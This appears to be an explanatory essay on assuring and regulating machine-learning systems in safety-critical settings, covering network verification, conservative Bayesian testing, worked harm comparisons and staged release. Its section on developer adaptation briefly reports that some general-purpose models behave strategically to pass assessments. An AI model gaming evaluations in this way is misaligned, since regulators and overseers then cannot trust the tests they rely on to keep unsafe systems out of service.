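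Some changes in a network's answer are also harmless. The train in the French railway example brakes for both a person and an animal, so confusing the two does not matter. A more useful property would forbid only dangerous errors. One contest test comes closer to this by checking whether an object detector still marks the same object with at least one box after small changes to the image. The winning tool proved this in 66 of 72 cases for a much reduced version of a common detector.

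Engineers can also prove properties of a whole control system. In another test, researchers combined networks with equations describing how a machine moves, then checked whether a safety condition would hold throughout a bounded set of states. The best tools proved that it would for six networks and that it would not for six others. These systems had only two to six variables, and the proofs assume that the equations are accurate. In a car, the controller would also need to know where the pedestrians are, so the problem of perception remains.

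Checking robustness is still worthwhile because it can show that ordinary sensor noise will not change a network's answer, and a counterexample gives developers something specific to fix. But in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) consider such results insufficient alone to justify a claim about a system's safety.

### Using earlier evidence to shorten a test

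Zhao and colleagues instead use conservative Bayesian inference to combine evidence from development with a record of operation. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a prior, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate, and updates it as results arrive. Few engineers can justify a prior that detailed. In the conservative version, the assessor states only part of it, such as 90 per cent confidence that the system fails on at most 1 use in 100,000, and fills in the rest in the way least favourable to the system.

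Suppose a learned shutdown function may fail at most once in 10,000 uses, and a regulator wants 95 per cent confidence that it meets this limit, p. The engineers have confidence θ that its failure probability is no higher than ε, which is 1 in 100,000. In the worst case that fits their belief, the failure probability is either exactly ε or just above p. After n uses without a failure, the confidence that the function meets the limit is at least

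θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The stronger the earlier evidence, the shorter the test.

| Prior confidence in at most 1 failure in 100,000 uses | Failure-free uses needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 70% | 23,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | None |

The simple formula, which uses no prior, requires about 30,000. With a prior confidence of 90 per cent, the engineers need slightly more than a quarter of that, and with 95 per cent, their claim rests entirely on their initial belief. With 50 per cent, they need slightly more than the simple formula requires, because the method assumes the worst about everything they have not justified.

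The method is conservative about whatever the prior leaves unspecified, but it assumes the engineers' stated confidence is correct. Suppose they claim 90 per cent prior confidence when their evidence supports only 50. After 8,300 failure-free uses, they would report 95 per cent confidence, but the same calculation starting from 50 per cent gives only 68. A function that fails twice as often as the limit allows would have a 19 per cent chance of passing this shorter test, compared with about 0.25 per cent for the full 30,000 uses.

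A prior of 90 per cent would be hard to justify. Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule for judging a development method by its record, a developer would need eight earlier products made the same way, all known to fail this rarely. Zhao and colleagues suggest using proofs and other evidence from development, but they leave the question of how to convert that evidence into a probability partly to future research. They also consider a prior based on the chance that a network is free of avoidable errors. Zhao and a colleague, Xiaowei Huang, later wrote with Bensalem and colleagues that failures in machine-learning models are so easy to find that a perfect model seems unlikely.

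The published forms of the method mostly assume that uses are independent, that the system does not change, and that the mix of operating conditions stays constant. The method is therefore best suited to a component that is not updated and works in a stable setting, such as one that inspects the same kind of weld in one factory. Zhao and colleagues also describe a cautious way to use it, in which operators restrict a system at first and relax the restrictions as confidence grows.

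### AI-written proofs and the missing specification

A proof covers only the property and the range of inputs that someone wrote down. A RoMA estimate covers only the chosen changes to the chosen images. The Bayesian calculation counts only events that its users have defined as failures and can detect. If engineers have overlooked a hazard, all three methods can produce reassuring results that don't account for it.

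By 2026, AI systems could write long mathematical proofs that a computer checks step by step, and they could also write solvers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak used the coding assistant Claude Code to create a solver called Vibecheck in two months. Ladner and colleagues report that it came second in the contest, which Bak helps organise, settling 3,108 questions to the winner's 3,164, with no incorrect results. Work that used to take specialist teams years is starting to take much less time. If AI-written solvers also produce proofs that a separate program can check, assessors will not need to trust code that an AI system wrote.

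Faster proofs help most where engineers already know what to prove. The ACAS Xu networks have a table to imitate and a few inputs with clear physical meanings, so engineers could use faster proofs to check many more properties. Nobody has a comparable definition of a pedestrian in a camera image, and even a faster solver could not prove that a network detects every pedestrian without one. A proof that Waymo's software met the design goal of not holding up buses would not have prevented its cars from passing stopped school buses.

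Even for ACAS Xu, writing the right property takes judgement. Katz and colleagues expected that "clear of conflict" would never be the worst advice when the other aircraft was far away and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks. They decided that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the property was wrong. In 2026, solvers also found violations in all 50 cases in a new test of whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, which broadly means that raising an input never moves an output in the wrong direction. An AI system could propose thousands of such properties and find the violations within hours, but people who understand air traffic would still have to decide which violations could cause a collision.

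## When each response does least harm

New assurance methods may seem only to postpone a choice between accepting more risk and prohibition, rather than offer a third response. Once engineers have assessed a brake controlled by machine learning, the regulator must still decide whether manufacturers can sell it. If the regulator approves it, society accepts the remaining risk. If not, manufacturers face what amounts to a ban.

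Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, want very strict safety cases but still let developers accept a doubt as residual risk when they cannot refute it.

Assurance is a rule for deciding case by case, whereas accepting more risk and prohibition each treat every system in a class alike. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* lists three corresponding options for a doctor whose patient may have tuberculosis: treat without testing, neither treat nor test, or test first. Every patient ends up either treated or untreated, but testing is a separate option because it leads doctors to treat some patients and not others.

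New assurance methods work only if their results can change the regulator's decision. A regulator who would approve the brake whatever the engineers found is accepting the risk, and one who would refuse it regardless is banning it.

### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose existing practice does 1 unit of harm a year. A good learned system would do 0.5 and a bad one 2, and nobody can tell them apart without a test. If p is the share of systems that are good, and the regulator approves a share a of the good ones and b of the bad ones, then

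expected harm = 1 − 0.5pa + (1 − p)b

because each good system approved saves 0.5 and each bad one adds 1.

| Share of systems that are good | Rule | Good systems approved | Bad systems approved | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Approve everything | 100% | 100% | 1.25 |
| 50% | Ban | None | None | 1.00 |
| 50% | Strong test | 90% | 10% | 0.825 |
| 50% | Weak test | 60% | 40% | 1.05 |
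| 90% | Approve everything | 100% | 100% | 0.65 |
| 90% | Ban | None | None | 1.00 |
| 90% | Overcautious test | 50% | 10% | 0.785 |

The weak test does more harm than a ban because the regulator trusts it too much. A bad system adds twice as much harm as a good one prevents, so approval is worthwhile only if a system has at least a two-in-three chance of being good. Passing the weak test raises that chance from 50 to only 60 per cent. When 90 per cent of systems are good, the overcautious test leads the regulator to reject systems it should approve, because a system that fails still has an 83 per cent chance of being good.

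### How common good systems are, and how well a test finds them

Each test is therefore useful only within a certain range. Medical researchers worked out the formulas for such ranges decades ago, and de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, set them out for doctors. With the harms assumed here, they give these limits:

| Test | A ban does least harm if the share of good systems is below | Approving everything does least harm if it is above |
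|---|---|---|
| Strong (90% and 10%) | 18% | 95% |
| Overcautious (50% and 10%) | 29% | 78% |
| Weak (60% and 40%) | 57% | 75% |

Which of the three responses does least harm depends on how common good systems are and how well assurance distinguishes them from bad ones. A better test makes testing the best response in a wider range of cases.

Nobody knows what share of learned systems are bad, and nobody has measured how often assessors accept a safety case for a bad one. Waymo's record and the accidents at Uber and Cruise suggest that companies put both good and bad systems on the road, but three companies are too few to estimate the share. Bloomfield and Rushby think that the usual ways of evaluating AI, such as random testing and having experts attack the system, give very low confidence.

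Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how much each piece of evidence adds to an assessor's earlier belief, and whether it would fit the opposite conclusion equally well. For example, a test that good systems pass nine times as often as bad ones gives stronger evidence than a test they pass only one and a half times as often. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies this method to the most advanced general-purpose models. According to the paper, the method should help people compare safety cases even if it can't produce an absolute probability that a system is safe.

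### Delay, withdrawal and other omissions

The comparison leaves out the time that testing takes. If 80 per cent of systems are good, approving everything gives an expected harm of 0.8 and using the strong test gives 0.66. In that case, if people will use the technology for ten years and the test takes more than about four of those years, approving everything does less harm.

The calculation also assumes that approval is permanent. Suppose half the systems are good, and the regulator approves every system but withdraws the bad ones after one year of the ten. The average harm is 0.80, slightly lower than with the strong test. If finding the bad systems takes five years, the average is 1.00, the same as with a ban. Accepting more risk is much easier to defend when a regulator can detect and remove bad systems quickly.

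Withdrawing a system cannot undo a catastrophe. If a bad system does 20 units of harm instead of 2, the strong test gives an expected harm of 1.725, and a ban would be better. To beat the ban, the test would have to pass fewer than about one bad system in 42. Bloomfield and Rushby want anyone approving a system to consider how much harm could occur before they noticed a mistake, and whether they could recover from it. They generally prefer an argument that the design rules out a disaster to a calculation that the disaster is unlikely. For example, a civil nuclear reactor can't explode like a bomb, because its core does not contain enough fissile material.

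An average also does not show who is harmed. *Levers for the Safe Adoption of AI* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 333 sources for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity. It concluded that AI's harms fall disproportionately on the people with the least power over its development. Many of its examples, such as the mistreatment of data labellers, would not appear in any count of crashes.

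Finally, developers may adapt to the strong test by learning how to get bad systems through it. The test loses its advantage over a ban once 45 per cent of bad systems pass. Coldicutt and colleagues warn that some general-purpose models behave strategically to pass assessments. The National Academies committee proposes that experts regularly change and randomise the test scenarios so that developers cannot design for particular cases. Adaptation can also help, because a demanding test gives developers a reason to build better systems.

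### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, a system stays off the market if its maker must show that it is safe, but reaches the market if the regulator must show that it is dangerous. Putting the burden of proof on makers lowers expected harm from 1.25 to 1.00 when half the systems are good, but raises it from 0.65 to 1.00 when 90 per cent are good.

The National Academies committee wants regulators to rely less on investigating accidents, and manufacturers to show that a system is "sufficiently safe" before it goes into broad use. Because this condition applies to broad use, it leaves room for trials. The committee also wants boards similar to those that review medical experiments on people. Companies would submit their plans in advance, and the board would review them again as the work progressed.

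Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, argue on economic grounds for control before release. In their model, developers are more optimistic than the rest of society about the harm their products will do, and the regulator cannot observe how optimistic each one is. A charge for harm done has little effect on a developer who expects to do none. Limited liability weakens the charge further, because a company cannot pay for damage beyond its means. The model assumes that developers are too optimistic and doesn't include a regulator who is too pessimistic.

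A requirement to write a safety case is weaker than a requirement to convince someone that the system is safe. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the UN rules require manufacturers to demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. UN News adds that auditors must check each manufacturer's safety management and that its simulators must meet credibility criteria.

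The proposed SELF DRIVE Act in the United States would stop states from banning a car once its manufacturer has developed a safety case that complies with the Act, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. The Center for Auto Safety (2026), a consumer group, told a House subcommittee that the draft would allow commercial deployment without even a minimal federal safety evaluation. If nobody has to judge the safety case, an unsafe system with a well-written case can enter service as easily as a safe system.

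### The case against proof before release

The strongest opposing view is that regulators who demand proof keep out too many good systems, because people blame them for the deaths they allow but not for the deaths they fail to prevent. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), published by the free-market foundation FEE, makes this argument about the FDA, the US drug regulator, and says the victims of rejected drugs lie in an "invisible graveyard". The Mercatus Center also argues that fear of blame has led the FDA to demand certainty that products will do no harm.

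Doctors may have a similar bias. De Rooij and colleagues report calculations that a doctor should treat a patient for a common form of tuberculosis once the chance of disease exceeds about 2 or 3 per cent. Most doctors say they would not treat until the chance reaches 20 to 50 per cent. They may consider a death caused by unnecessary treatment worse than a death from untreated disease, but scarce resources may also influence them.

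Conventional standards of proof can have the same effect without any bias. Suppose harm is proportional to a system's failure rate, half the systems are good, and a regulator requires a failure-free run long enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a system does no more harm than existing practice. As with the emergency brake, only 22 per cent of good systems would pass, along with about 0.25 per cent of bad ones, and expected harm would be about 0.95 times that of existing practice. A run less than half as long would give only 75 per cent confidence, but 50 per cent of good systems and about 6 per cent of bad ones would pass, and expected harm would fall to about 0.91.

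Montazerhodjat and Lo, in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, made a similar calculation for drugs. Clinical trials conventionally allow a 2.5 per cent chance of approving a drug that does not work. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective treatment, they found that allowing a 27.9 per cent chance would minimise the expected harm.

*First, Do No Harm* (2023) also objects on practical grounds to government approval of AI applications, arguing that a new agency would need years to hire scarce experts and settle its procedures, and that the technology would have changed by then. The paper predicts that such schemes are likely to fail, though it accepts that governments must manage the risks in some way.

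These arguments show that a fixed standard of proof can cause deaths, but not that makers should be free of the burden of proof. Montazerhodjat and Lo also found that 2.5 per cent was too lenient for less deadly diseases such as prostate cancer. The right standard depends on how dangerous existing practice is and how much damage a bad product could do. A dying patient with no other treatment has little to lose and can agree to the risk, but neither is usually true of a pedestrian. The drug calculation also concerns how to judge the results of controlled trials, not whether to sell drugs without them. For learned systems, the equivalent would be a trial in which the regulator limits how many people face the risk.

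### Release in stages

Guerreiro and colleagues find that the best policy in their model has two stages. The regulator permits full release at once if each user's expected benefit exceeds the expected harm their use does to everyone. Otherwise, the regulator limits the number of users during a trial, then approves the product or orders its withdrawal.

The invented numbers lead to a similar rule. Suppose a year in service reveals whether a system is good, however many people use it. The regulator can release every system for that year and then withdraw the bad ones, or run a very small trial for the year and then release the good ones.

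| Share of systems that are good | Full release, then withdrawal of bad systems | Small trial, then release of good systems |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.775 |
| 90% | 0.56 | 0.595 |

The small trial does less harm than full release when bad systems are common, but more when they are rare. In practice a small trial also reveals less, so the regulator must decide how large to make it.

If nobody can reverse a release, the economists' model has no trial stage, and the regulator can only approve or forbid the product. The objection that assurance amounts to either accepting more risk or prohibition is then correct within the model, which assumes that people learn about a product's harms only by releasing it. In practice, engineers can still learn something from simulators and test tracks.

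Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how fast a fleet can grow. They use conservative Bayesian inference, starting with the engineers' confidence that the vehicles have no dangerous design fault. Once the fleet has operated for a period without a mishap, they calculate its confidence horizon, which is how much further it can operate with, say, a 95 per cent chance of no mishap.

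| Initial confidence that there is no dangerous fault | Further operation with a 95% chance of no mishap |
|---|---|
| 50% | One fifth of the operation so far |
| 82% | As much as the operation so far |
| 92% | 5 times the operation so far |
| 95% | 100 times the operation so far |

Engineers who are only 50 per cent confident can still proceed, but in small steps. Ten months without a mishap would justify two more months with the same number of vehicles. The bottom row again depends almost entirely on prior belief.

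A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster. Suppose a mine runs five driverless trucks for two years without a mishap, and its engineers started with 92 per cent confidence. The fleet has completed 120 truck-months, so its horizon is another 600 truck-months. Five trucks would take ten years to complete those, but if the mine adds ten trucks a month, the fleet will complete them in only about ten months. If the mine instead adds three trucks a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon never falls below about 15 months.

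This method, like other forms of conservative Bayesian inference, needs stable conditions, so it suits mines and factories much better than public roads. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes later work that applies existing evidence to an updated vehicle, but some of that work requires an argument that the update made the vehicle safer. For cars that depend heavily on machine learning, which are unlikely to be faultless, Bishop and colleagues recommend the method only for early operation, assuming a very low failure rate instead of perfection.

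A single mishap reduces the calculated confidence to zero, although even an acceptably safe car will eventually have one. If the target is one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, a car that exactly meets it has about a 10 per cent chance of an accident in the first 10 million. Bishop and colleagues had no method for deciding whether a car that had an early accident was unlucky or unsafe. A regulator who permits a staged release therefore needs to decide beforehand which events will stop the fleet from growing and which will take it off the road.
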